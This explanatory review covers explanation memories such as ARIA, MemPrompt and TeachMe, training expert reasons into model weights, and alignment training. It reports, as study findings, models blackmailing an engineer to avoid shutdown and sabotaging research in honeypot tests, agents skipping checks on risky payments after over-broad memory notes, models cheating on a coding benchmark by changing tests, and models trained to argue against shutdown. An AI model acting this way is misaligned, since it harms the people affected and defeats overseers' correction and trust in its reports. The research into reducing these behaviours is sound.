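*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) gave GPT-3 a memory of users' corrections. When a user asked for a word similar to "good", GPT-3 answered "wood" because it interpreted "similar" as similar in sound. The user explained that "similar to" referred to meaning, and the system saved this explanation with the question. When a later question resembled the saved one, the system added the explanation to GPT-3's input. GPT-3's output also included its interpretation of each question, so users could correct a misunderstanding without knowing the right answer.

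The search relies on similar questions leading to similar mistakes that need the same correction. It worked for reworded questions from simulated users, but it may miss the link between the Sunday dinner and the Saturday hotel, which need the same reason even though they look different.

*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a system that let users correct a model's beliefs about the world. TeachMe answered each science question with a short proof. In one exchange, it concluded that a magnet can attract a penny. The user added that pennies are made of copper, then rejected TeachMe's next premise, that magnets attract copper. TeachMe saved both corrections and used the one about magnets and copper to answer a question about a copper pan.

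Eight of the researchers' colleagues each corrected TeachMe on five questions, which took 19 minutes on average. On 26 other questions about the same five facts, its average score rose from 38% to 55%. Of the 208 answers for all eight users, 41 changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. About a fifth of the improved answers had bad proofs, so part of the gain was luck. Finding the right correction was easy, because each memory held only a few corrections and every test question was about something the user had just taught.

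Saving reasoning that annotators have corrected and adding it to later prompts might also replace fine-tuning in some classification tasks, but the evidence is preliminary.

### From a query to a stored rule

ARIA, the system that He and colleagues built, handles the whole process from detecting uncertainty to reusing explanations. It checks whether a new TikTok Pay customer is the same person as someone on a watchlist. A match usually stops the customer from opening an account.

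In one illustrative case, the customer is Li Xiaoming and the watchlist has a Li Xiao Ming with the same date of birth but no nationality. ARIA provisionally decides that they match. It then answers a set of questions about its evidence, its assumptions, the rules it has and how it decided similar cases. The answers show that it assumed the missing nationality doesn't matter and that it has no rule about this. It uses these answers to rate its confidence as high, moderate or low. If the rating is moderate or low and it has queries left, it asks an expert about the specific gap it found.

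The expert also sees ARIA's answers to its own questions. From these she can tell exactly what is missing, but reading the model's reasoning first could influence her reply.

ARIA splits the reply into separate entries. In another example, the expert confirms that "Siti Aishah binti Hamid" is the "Aishah Hamid" on the watchlist. She adds that for this category of politically exposed person, the month and year of birth are enough if the other details agree. ARIA saves the case as an example and the policy as a rule. Each entry has a date and a status of valid, potentially outdated or superseded.

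Next, ARIA searches for existing entries with a similar meaning, and the language model compares them with the new one. Suppose an old rule requires Chinese names to match exactly when spelled in Latin letters, and an expert now accepts "Zhang" for "Zang" if the other details match closely. ARIA marks the old rule as superseded and links it to the new one. If the expert had mentioned only common names with identical dates of birth, she might have meant an exception to the old rule rather than a replacement, and ARIA would ask her which she meant.

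When a new case arrives, ARIA ranks the entries by a score:

score = validity × e^(−λ × age) × relevance

Validity is 1 for a valid entry, 0 for a superseded one and in between for a potentially outdated one. Age is the time since a person last confirmed the entry or its status changed, and λ sets how quickly the score falls with age. Relevance measures how close the entry's meaning is to the case. Because the three factors are multiplied, a superseded entry scores zero however relevant it is.

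The age factor can lower the score of a valid rule and raise the score of a doubtful one. If λ is 0.01 per day, a valid rule that an expert last confirmed 100 days ago keeps only 37% of its score and ranks below a rule from yesterday that is 40% as relevant. Using a rule doesn't refresh its date, so a good rule that lets ARIA decide confidently without further queries gradually falls in the ranking. Marking a rule as potentially outdated does reset its date. If such rules have a validity of 0.5, marking the 100-day-old rule would raise it from 37% to 50% of its full score. Storing the date of confirmation separately from the date of the status change would prevent this increase.

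### The trial at TikTok Pay

He et al. ran ARIA on 11,846 real cases in chronological order, only 156 of which were true matches. Members of TikTok's compliance teams answered its queries. The table shows results for GPT-4o with 100 queries, converted from the published rates into numbers of cases.

| Version of ARIA | True matches found (of 156) | False alarms (of 11,690 non-matches) |
|---|---|---|
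| Full system | 130 | 3,010 |
| Experts give only labels | 124 | 3,340 |
| No checks for conflicting entries | 125 | 3,360 |
| No self-questioning | 127 | 3,130 |
| No preference for recent entries | 130 | 3,110 |

With full replies instead of labels, ARIA's sensitivity (the share of true matches found) was 0.833 rather than 0.795, and its specificity (the share of non-matches correctly cleared) was 0.742 rather than 0.714. It found about 6 more matches and raised about 330 fewer false alarms. The difference in matches could easily be due to chance. The difference in false alarms is too large to be chance, but both results may depend on which 100 cases ARIA happened to ask about.

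The trial counted all queries equally, whether the expert gave a label or a long explanation. But explanations could have taken much longer than labels and still saved time overall. Experts need about 12 minutes to review a case from scratch. If they had to review every false alarm, 330 fewer false alarms would save about 66 hours, so each of the 100 replies could take about 40 minutes longer than a label before it used up the time saved.

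This is the most direct evidence so far that explanations from real experts help a language model on later cases. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the labels-only version also lacked rules and clarifications. ARIA also did no better than with labels alone when it collected full replies but didn't check them against each other (third row of the table).

ARIA was still far from replacing the experts. The full version raised about 23 false alarms for every match it found. With no limit on queries, it asked the experts 3,121 times, found 147 matches and raised about 1,390 false alarms. If it adopted the expert's answer whenever it asked, all the remaining errors were in cases it was confident enough to decide without asking, and roughly one in six of those decisions was wrong.

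He and colleagues also tested ARIA on identifying 41 types of clause in commercial contracts. With 2,000 queries, it got 63.6% right, compared with 48.7% for GPT-4o alone and 57.9% for a system that asked whenever its confidence was low. In this test, however, another language model played the expert.

### How general a stored answer should be

An expert's reply may be too specific to one case to help with the next. In *How²*, Dagan, Keller and Lascarides (2025) measured this with an agent that had to craft items in a version of Minecraft. The agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B and could ask a simulated teacher how to make an item, such as a glass bottle.

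The most specific teacher listed exact moves, such as moving one piece of glass from inventory slot I16 to square A1 of the crafting grid. Another grouped the work into subgoals (smelt the sand, then put glass in squares A1, A3 and B2) without saying where anything was in the inventory. The most general described three pieces of glass in a small V shape. In the test with the most repetition, 570 tasks involved only 107 different items, but the contents of the inventory varied. The first four rows of the table show the share of tasks the agent completed. Without help, it completed 0.21 of them.

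| Teacher's answer | Asking afresh | Reusing saved answers as they are | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact moves | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Moves without inventory positions | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Moves grouped into subgoals | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| General description | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| *Share of tasks in which the agent consulted the teacher* | *0.92* | *0.26* | *0.53* |

Exact moves worked best when fresh and worst when the agent reused them, because the materials were no longer in the same slots. Subgoal plans lost only 0.10 when reused. Part of the loss came from 100 tasks in which the item was impossible to make, which the agent could infer from a fresh reply but not from a saved recipe.

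The full system adds two steps. The *parsing* step rewrites each answer before saving it, for example by replacing "slot I12" with "oak log", and files it under the names of related items. The *relevance* step has the model check whether a saved answer fits the current inventory. If none fits, the agent asks the teacher again. With both steps, the agent consulted the teacher in 53% of tasks instead of 92%, and its average success was 0.50 instead of 0.54. But it consulted the teacher in twice as many tasks as when it simply reused answers, so some of the benefit of the two steps came from asking more often.

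These teachers were always right, and they explained how to do something, not why. The details to remove were also obvious, since a recipe never depends on an inventory slot. The expense expert's reply is harder to generalise, because "client" in "the client chose the date" might be an incidental detail or a real limit on the rule.

The system could postpone that decision. In *ADAMEM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent kept raw records of past successes and wrote a short strategy from them only when it faced a new situation. On simulated household tasks, this did up to 13% better than memories with fixed contents. The records came from the agent's own experience, not from people's explanations, but an expense system could similarly save the expert's full reply and work out what it implies for hotels when a hotel claim arrives.

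### Finding the right entry

TeachMe searched its memory for facts that shared words with the question. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 of its failures in tests with a simulated user. In 27 of them, the right fact was in memory but the search missed it, while in only 12 the fact was not in memory. The search could also return a sentence that led TeachMe to a wrong answer. For a question about which animals breathe with gills, it returned a user's sentence about animals navigating by magnetic patterns, and TeachMe changed its answer from salmon to penguins.

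Retrieval also depends on how the system files an entry. Searching the text of the facts put the right one among the top five results 51% of the time, compared with 37% for searching the earlier questions that had prompted those facts. This suggests filing the expert's reply under "no choice about the date" rather than under the Sunday dinner, where MemPrompt would put it.

Most newer systems compare numerical representations of meaning, so they can match "hotel" with "accommodation". *SYNAPSE* (2026) argues that such searches still struggle when two texts are causally connected but describe quite different things. Its system stores links between memories and follows them from one to the next. A search could then get from "site visit early on Sunday" to "had to stay on Saturday night", and from there to the rule about choice.

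A search can also find very similar cases but miss the condition that decides between them. In an example from *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), an agent had to predict what would happen if it tried to pick up a soap bottle. It retrieved similar pickups that had succeeded and predicted success, but this time the command did nothing. The two Saturday hotel claims would cause the same problem, because both resemble any earlier hotel claim that the company paid.

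Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents*, call such results "relevant noise". Their system ranks entries by a weighted sum of similarity and usefulness. It estimates usefulness by comparing the agent's results with and without the retrieved entries, which also prevents an irrelevant entry from getting credit for an easy task. Scores are more random for entries with little track record, so that new entries are sometimes retrieved. An expense system could estimate usefulness this way only for claims where someone had checked the right decision. Wu and colleagues' system also consults a stronger model before a human expert, though in their tests another model played the expert. That order suits mathematics better than a company's unwritten rules.

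An agent may fail to apply a rule even when the search finds it. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) tested whether an agent would apply rules that a user had stated earlier. One memory system retrieved the passage containing the rule in all 20 scenarios, but the agent failed in 13 of them. In 12 of those failures, the rule's original wording was in the agent's input, as one remark among many in one of ten passages. The expense system should therefore give the model the expert's reason separately rather than within a transcript of her replies.

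*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect of these problems. When 20 models received the right entries, they answered 79–96% of questions about long generated conversations correctly. When they had to build, update and search their own memories, average accuracy fell to 48% for open-weight models and 57% for proprietary ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 96% to 70%. No model saved more than a quarter of what the annotators had marked as worth keeping. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, since GPT-5.6 Sol saved only 13% and still answered most questions correctly.

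### Rules that become too broad

Memory systems usually shorten a rule when they save it, and the condition for applying it is easily lost. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four memory systems on short essays containing rules with an "only if". In one essay, a character called Thorne builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The memory recorded that he builds them and that he keeps a chart of his motivation, but not the threshold, so the answering model lacked the information to work out what he would do at 5 out of 10. Using a stronger model to manage the memory generally didn't help. Saving every conversation word for word kept the conditions but made scattered facts harder to find.

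*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can skip necessary checks when their notes leave out the limits of an instruction. During minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, a scripted user told agents to stop asking for confirmation. The agents then wrote notes for future sessions. Of 599 notes scored with a rubric, 93% were rated broader than the instruction. The agents were later given simulated high-stakes tasks in which something was wrong, such as a large payment to an unverified account. With the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in 66–81% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35–58%, compared with less than 1% without any memory.

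Giving the agents the original conversation instead of their notes usually reduced unsafe actions, but these still occurred in 10–60% of runs because a model can also interpret a correctly worded instruction too broadly. The ratings of how broad a note was did not consistently predict unsafe behaviour, so a manager who reads through an explanation memory could miss the entries that will lead to it.

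Stronger models are not always safer. In another experiment, agents properly updated some outdated software tests and made notes on the procedure. With these notes, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 74% of runs on a coding benchmark, up from 29% without them, mostly by changing tests. Claude Fable 5's rate barely changed, rising from 18% to 19%.

The instructions quoted in this study contain no reasons. An instruction that gave one, such as "No need to check with me, because we can restore these files", might have been harder to apply to a payment. Liang and colleagues did not test this, although doing so would show directly whether a reason helps a model apply a rule only where it was meant to apply.

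Other systems try to record the limits explicitly. *Remembering Is Not Enough* attaches conditions to each rule for when to use it and when to avoid it, and has the model check them when it retrieves the rule. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), which is about extracting rules from experienced practitioners, measures how much scope each extracted rule has gained or lost compared with the original. For the expense system, an entry might look like this.

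| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Expert's words | "The client chose the date. For weekend spending, ask whether he had a choice." |
| Rule | Pay for weekend spending if the employee had no choice about the date |
| Use when | The only objection to the claim is that it was for a weekend |
| Avoid when | Someone else is already paying, or the policy excludes the item on any day |
| Cases | Sunday dinner with a client (pay); Saturday hotel after the work had ended (refuse) |
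| Source and status | Finance expert; date she last confirmed it; valid |

The "use when" line keeps the model from applying the rule to stolen phones, and the expert's own words let someone check whether the rule goes beyond what she wrote. The model could still misread any of these lines, so the system also needs to test the rule. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tests each lesson on other cases before saving it, and reports that narrowing a lesson's scope can repair some harmful lessons without losing what was useful in them.

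An agent can derive the same lesson many times and still be wrong, so lessons need to be tested. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a rule that an agent had derived in many episodes. The rule was to keep requesting pages of results until a page had fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page. After a person reworded the rule, the score on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7 to 73.0. Similarly, fifty approvals that all suggest "pay for client dinners" would show that client dinners are common, but not that the rule is right.

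### Disagreements and outdated entries

Suppose the finance expert's colleague in another office answers a query by saying that the company pays for weekend spending only if a manager approved it beforehand. The company may have changed its policy, the two offices may have different rules, or one of the experts may be wrong. The wording of the two entries would be the same whichever of these is true.

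Preferring the newest entry is right only if the policy has changed. If two experts disagree, it would make the policy depend on who answered last. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* notes that "dreaming", Anthropic's process for tidying an agent's memory, settles contradictions in favor of the newest entry. ARIA can ask for clarification, which is safer but uses up a query, and the question would have to go to someone with the authority to decide.

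There is little research on this problem. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues assumed a single user and questions of fact. *MemConflict* (2026), a test of how memory systems handle conflicting information, leaves conflicts among several users to future work. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) comes closer, because it treats disagreement between sources separately from change over time and lets a system decline to answer. However, it concerns records of one person's behaviour, where there is a fact to find. Two finance experts may disagree about what the policy ought to be, which searching the records can't resolve.

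Outdated entries produce confident errors, because an agent that finds a clear rule has no reason to ask whether it still applies. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore has the agent ask questions before it acts and accept corrections afterwards, and both can change the saved notes. The users in its experiments were simulated. Models are also poor at deleting entries that a correction has made obsolete. When Tao and colleagues gave models the correct existing memory and the new conversation, the best score for choosing which entries to delete was 41 out of 100.

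After a correction, the system must also decide how many other entries to distrust. If the expert corrects the limit for hotel prices, only that entry may be out of date, but if the company has rewritten its travel policy, most of the memory is suspect. *RegimeCouncil* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns from delayed feedback whether to distrust a single record or become more cautious about the whole store. It did better than the stronger of the two fixed approaches in all 30 settings tested.

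Those tests involved changing facts. For rules, stored reasons could help identify which ones have expired. Suppose an entry reads "refuse claims without a paper receipt, because the tax office doesn't accept scans". When the tax office starts accepting scans, the system can search for every entry that gives this reason and ask the expert about them. If she had given only the rule, nothing in the memory would connect it to the change.

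## Training explanations into the model

An entry in an explanation memory helps only if the search finds it. Developers can instead train the expert's reason into the model's weights, where it could affect every claim, including those the model is confident about. But ordinary fine-tuning only rewards a model for producing certain text, so a model that has learned to repeat the expert's remark about choice may still get the Saturday hotel wrong.

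| Method | What the expense model would train on | What the training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with reasons | The Sunday dinner claim, followed by "Pay, because the client chose the date" | Writing that decision and that reason |
| Documents | An invented staff newsletter about why the company asks whether employees had a choice | Predicting the newsletter's text |
| Distillation | Many claims, without the expert's explanation | Deciding as the model would if it had the explanation |

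Training on cases with reasons has a mixed record. None of the studies that Hase and Bansal reviewed found that it improved accuracy. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) reports a gain on classification tasks for Mistral, a more recent model. Explanations worked better than random words in their place, so their content seems to have mattered. But random words also worked better than no explanation, so part of the gain did not come from the reasons.

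In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can carry out a procedure that its training documents state but never demonstrate. They trained models on the source code of short invented functions, then asked for the functions' outputs without showing the code. This worked only when the models had also practiced on other functions, for which they had both the code and worked examples. With this practice, one piece of code taught Qwen3-14B about as much as 100 worked examples.

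The models still ran the functions less reliably than when the code was in their input. They also learned better from code than from English descriptions, which are what an expert would write. For the expense model, the result suggests training on old reasons together with the claims they settled, so that a new reason could have some effect before anyone has examples of it.

### Fine-tuning compared with in-context learning

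A model trained on "B's mother is A" often can't answer "Who is A's son?", although it can if the sentence is in its input. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues studied this difference in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), using invented facts that Gemini 1.5 Flash could not already know. They either fine-tuned the model on documents or put the documents in its input, then tested it on conclusions that followed from the documents but were not stated in them.

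One set of documents named fictional celebrities and then described them, for example as the director of a certain film. In the test, the model had to name the celebrity from the description. It got nearly every answer right with the documents in its input but nearly every answer wrong after fine-tuning, because it chose names that had followed descriptions in training.

In-context learning had a smaller, moderate advantage over fine-tuning on another dataset, whose facts formed a larger structure. This dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects under nonsense names. For example, the model had to infer that gruds are rony from the statements that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony. Fine-tuning by itself let the model reverse some facts, perhaps because related facts provided hints. Both methods did badly when the documents stated only which larger category something belonged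 to and the model had to infer the rest. The expense model would face a similar task if it were told only that the weekend rule covers a new kind of claim.

Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by adding a model's inferences to the training data. They put the training documents in the model's input and had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences. Fine-tuning on this larger set often did better than in-context learning. An expense system could likewise write out what the expert's reply implies for hotels, trains and conferences. She should check a sample, because training would also put any wrong inferences into the weights.

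In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the model learned from eight examples how to transform mathematical expressions using an invented procedure. Adding a note on the type of expression before each answer improved its results, but adding it afterwards did not. As with some of the gains in Ye and Durrett's tests, the benefit may have come from writing the note before each new answer rather than from learning much more about the procedure. Lampinen and colleagues call these results preliminary. All their experiments used Gemini models.

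### Learning to do without the explanation

Distillation makes more direct use of in-context learning. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, describe a version that would work as follows for the expense model. The developers make two copies of the model. The first, the learner, receives a claim without the expert's explanation and writes a decision. The second, the informed copy, receives the claim, the explanation and the learner's decision, and calculates how probable it would have found each word. (Researchers usually call the two copies "student" and "teacher".) Training changes the learner's weights to reduce the difference at each word:

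D = Σ s(w) log [s(w) / t(w)]

Here s(w) and t(w) are the probabilities that the learner and the informed copy give to *w*, and the sum covers the possible next words. Suppose the claim is for the hotel before the client's site visit. The learner gives "pay" a probability of 0.3 and "refuse" 0.7, while the informed copy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, D is 1.03. If training raises the learner's probability of "pay" to 0.8, D falls to 0.04. After training on many claims, the learner should decide without the explanation much as the informed copy decides with it.

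In older forms of distillation, the learner imitated answers that the informed copy had written. Ye and colleagues have the learner write its own answers, so that training corrects the mistakes it makes. They tested this with lessons that models had written about their own earlier attempts at mathematics problems and two puzzle games. The table shows the percentage of new problems solved, using the best of 300 sets of lessons for each task.

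| Task | No lessons | Lessons in the input | Older distillation | New distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake (a maze with holes) | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban (pushing a box to a target) | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

The models kept the benefit of the lessons after the text was removed. The figures don't show that storing lessons in the weights works better than putting them in the input, because the learner also practised on problems that the original model had not seen. The differences between the two kinds of distillation are small. In Sokoban, the new method solved three more of the 128 test games than the other. Ye and colleagues also used test scores to choose which saved version of each model to report.

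On mathematics, putting complete records of earlier attempts in the input lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 70.5%, while general lessons drawn from such records raised it to 77.4%. A company would therefore probably do better to distil an expert's rule into the model than a transcript of her replies.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the same model as both teacher and student, and include an expert's answer to each question in the teacher's input. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about natural disasters that happened after its original training. Some test questions were about the disasters themselves, and others depended on those facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

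| Method | Direct questions fully correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the input | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation taught the model facts in a form it could use more flexibly, but a memory with perfect search would have done at least as well. With self-distillation, the model also learned three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning it got worse at each skill once training on the next began.

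Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took about four times as long. It worked worse than ordinary fine-tuning for a 3-billion-weight model because the model couldn't use the expert's answers well enough. It can also be unstable if the informed copy changes as fast as the learner. In Ye and colleagues' Sokoban test, using the same changing weights for both reduced the score from 53.9% to 18.8%. Shenfeld and colleagues instead updated the informed copy gradually to follow the learner.

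The learner never receives the privileged text during training, as *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) describes, and this causes a further problem. *When Context Returns* (2026) found that putting the original text back into a distilled model's input often made the model worse, even on cases it had solved without the text. Extra training to keep the model's answers the same with and without the text reduced the harm in 12 of 14 settings. An expense system could have this problem if it trained a reason into the weights and also retrieved it from memory.

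### Teaching a model why it should behave well

Anthropic has used both documents and cases with reasons to correct serious misbehaviour in its Claude models. In 2025 tests with fictional scenarios, models from several companies sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's safety training had a gap, because it consisted almost entirely of conversations, while in the tests the model acted on its own with tools. They suggest that in such unfamiliar situations the model fell back on how AIs behave in the texts it first learned from, including science fiction.

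The researchers measured misbehaviour with *honeypots*, scenarios that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal. Their main measure was how often the model misbehaved, averaged across blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant had not taken the unethical option. Although every example showed the right behaviour, the rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

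They then generated new answers with extra instructions in the model's input, such as to be open about uncertainty and work within established rules. They removed the instructions before training, much as distillation removes the explanation. In these answers the assistant still resisted the temptation, but discussed its ethical reasons more. Training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 examples, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. But the instructions may also have improved the answers in other ways.

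Another dataset, *difficult advice*, was much less like the test. In these conversations, the user has the dilemma. One user, who protects a power grid from cyberattacks, asks whether automatic defences should be able to do more without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold and discusses how to make the defences faster while keeping people in charge of the serious decisions. The dataset had only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the largest set of honeypot examples, but it reduced misbehaviour by as much. It also led to better results on a broader assessment of Claude's behaviour, which suggests that what Claude learned applied beyond the tested scenarios.

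In the last step of writing the difficult-advice conversations, Claude reread each one alongside the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the reply to fit the constitution better. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% rather than about 1%. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%. The rewriting could have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues also report no control in which the replies contained equally long but irrelevant reasoning.

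The researchers taught the model the constitution itself through documents that Claude had written, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. They added stories about AIs that behave well, with narration explaining the characters' decisions. The stories did not target blackmail or the other honeypots, but a large set of documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Documents also taught facts about the constitution better than chats with the same content.

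Models that recalled the constitution better tended to blackmail less, so they had probably done more than memorise it. But these models had often been trained on more documents, which could have improved recall and behaviour separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so they had not fully adopted the description of Claude as a description of themselves.

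The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. This was a fairly mild test of persistence, because the rewards also encouraged harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that variety in training also helped. The model improved slightly faster on the honeypots when ordinary safety exercises included descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied instructions.

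Kutasov and colleagues describe these methods as only part of a solution and don't expect them to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. They also can't fully explain why the methods work. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the original blackmail-style tests, but those tests cover a limited range of situations. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and other developers may get different results.

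### The same examples with different reasons

The reasons given in a model's earlier training documents can affect what it learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed this with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. One copy trained on documents that explained an assistant's taste in cheese by its concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained the same taste by its attachment to America. Both then trained on identical conversations in which the assistant stated preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

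The first copy later preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents alone had a weaker effect than the documents and conversations together. The approved Sunday dinner is ambiguous in the same way, because the expert might have approved it because the client was important or because the employee had no choice. A document that gave the company's reason could influence which of these reasons the model learned from a thousand approvals.

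Li and colleagues then tried to use the method to reduce misbehaviour like that in Anthropic's tests. They wrote documents explaining, for example, why a model should not let a fear of being shut down distort its judgement. The table shows how often the models misbehaved.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
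| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The advantage of training on the documents may shrink with more data. After training on enough conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B rarely misbehaved whether or not it had also trained on the documents, so the test was too easy to show any remaining difference.

They also tested whether the reasons in the documents mattered. One version stated five rules, another added reasons for them, and a third added more detailed rules until it was as long as the version with reasons. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but reasons were better at preventing one fault, in which a model reinterpreted a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this fault appeared 20% of the time with the plain rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with reasons.

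Training on documents does not always have a lasting effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AIs choose well, with explanations of why they avoided the alternative, and another copy on scenarios in which AIs choose badly. After further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the first copy still did better on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, but the two copies did not differ consistently in realistic conversations and tasks with tools.

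One possible explanation is that OpenAI deliberately left out safety training after the documents, whereas Li and colleagues found that documents worked well only when followed by examples of the right behaviour. OpenAI's documents also described fictional AIs instead of teaching the model's own rules. Other training methods can produce broad improvements too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that rewarding good behaviour in realistic scenarios also improved behaviour in areas outside the training.

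### How much the content of the reason matters

In experiments on small models, researchers can change one part of the training at a time. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to put its final answer in a box, using only mathematics problems. They then tested whether the model would also box its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. In some versions of the training, they added a sentence to the start of each training answer.

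| Added sentence | Non-mathematical answers in a box |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |

The sentence about boxes worked best, but an unrelated sentence produced more than half of the gain. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain this, though they suggest that the unrelated sentence may encourage the model to treat any question as an exercise with a formatted answer. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects. The sentence about boxes is barely a reason, since it describes what the model does but not why. After training, the model tends to write this sentence and then act consistently with it.

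The tests on animal welfare used fuller reasons. In one example, every version of the training data recommends moving a harmless spider outside. The reason in one version is that the spider may be able to suffer, and the reason in the control is that moving it avoids a mess. Models trained on welfare reasons showed more concern for animals on new questions than models trained on the control, and they gave normal answers to coding questions. But the test scored how much concern the answers expressed, and the welfare reasons already expressed more concern than the control reasons, so the models may have learned to mention suffering without learning to decide differently because of it.

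The third test trained models to argue against being shut down. The version with the most explicit personal reasons had the strongest effect in new scenarios. The control for that version also included arguments for keeping the system running, for example to avoid losing accumulated context, so the test compared two kinds of reason and can't show the effect of training without reasons.

Training on another model's reasons also made a small model worse at difficult science questions. It scored about 73% before training and between 57% and 60% after learning from reasons written by GPT-4.1 or Sonnet 5. When it had rewritten the reasons itself, it scored 67–69%, but it showed the intended behaviour less strongly. Scores on a general-knowledge test did not clearly differ, so the damage may be limited to some kinds of task.

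De la Fuente and Conmy found a similar loss in the models that Li and colleagues had released. Qwen3-32B answered about 70% of the science questions correctly before training, 46% after training on the conversations alone, and 57% after training on the documents and then the conversations. In their own version of the conversation training, De la Fuente and Conmy mixed in the model's own answers to ordinary questions. The science score stayed at 69%, and misbehaviour fell from more than 40% in the original model to 4%. When the ordinary questions came only after the safety training, the science score recovered but misbehaviour returned to about 41%.

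Harmless later training can erase much of a lesson. When the two released models trained further on ordinary questions, the one trained without documents lost up to 88% of its improvement in behaviour, compared with up to 39% for the one trained with them. These figures come from one run per model, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the documents helped the lesson last.

### Weights or memory

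No model in these experiments asked a person for a reason. Developers or other models wrote the reasons in advance, usually in large quantities. Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens of documents, while the finance expert's reply about the dinner is about 20 words long. To train that reply into its weights, a model would probably have to expand it into many cases and documents, guessing at its scope and exceptions. ARIA and How² can use a single reply on the next case without this step.

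| | Explanation memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Adding an entry is cheap, but each claim needs a search and a longer input | Each update needs a training run, but new claims need no search or extra text |
| Readability | A manager can read what the model will be given | A manager can read the training text but not what the model learned from it |
| Correction | Someone edits or deletes the entry | Developers retrain the model and check what else changed |
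| Forgetting | The entry stays, although the search may stop finding it | Later training can erase the lesson, and the lesson can damage other abilities |
| Reach | Claims for which the search finds the entry | Potentially every claim, including some where the reason doesn't apply |

The main advantage of training explanations into the weights is that a reason learned this way could prevent a confident error even when a search of stored explanations finds nothing. Nobody has compared training with search on the same explanations from the same experts, so how often this would happen is unknown. Showing that the decision changed because of the reason would also require tests of faithful use.

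Until someone makes that comparison, it seems sensible to put new reasons in memory and train in only those that apply widely and that the expert has confirmed over many claims. The company should keep the text of every reason it trains in and the claims that were settled by it. Rerunning those claims after each later round of training, even on something unrelated, would show whether the model still decides them as the expert did.

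## Telling a learned framework from remembered cases

Rerunning old claims can show that the expense model still gives the expert's answers, but a model that had only memorised those claims would also pass. To test whether the model applies her reason, someone has to change the claims in ways that should change its answers if it does.

### Changing one detail at a time

A *counterfactual test* compares a model's answer to a case with its answer to an altered copy. Suppose the model approves the Sunday dinner "because the client chose the date". Its answer should then change if someone else chose the date, but not if only the restaurant is different.

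| Change to the Sunday dinner | Answer if the employee's choice decides | What the opposite answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
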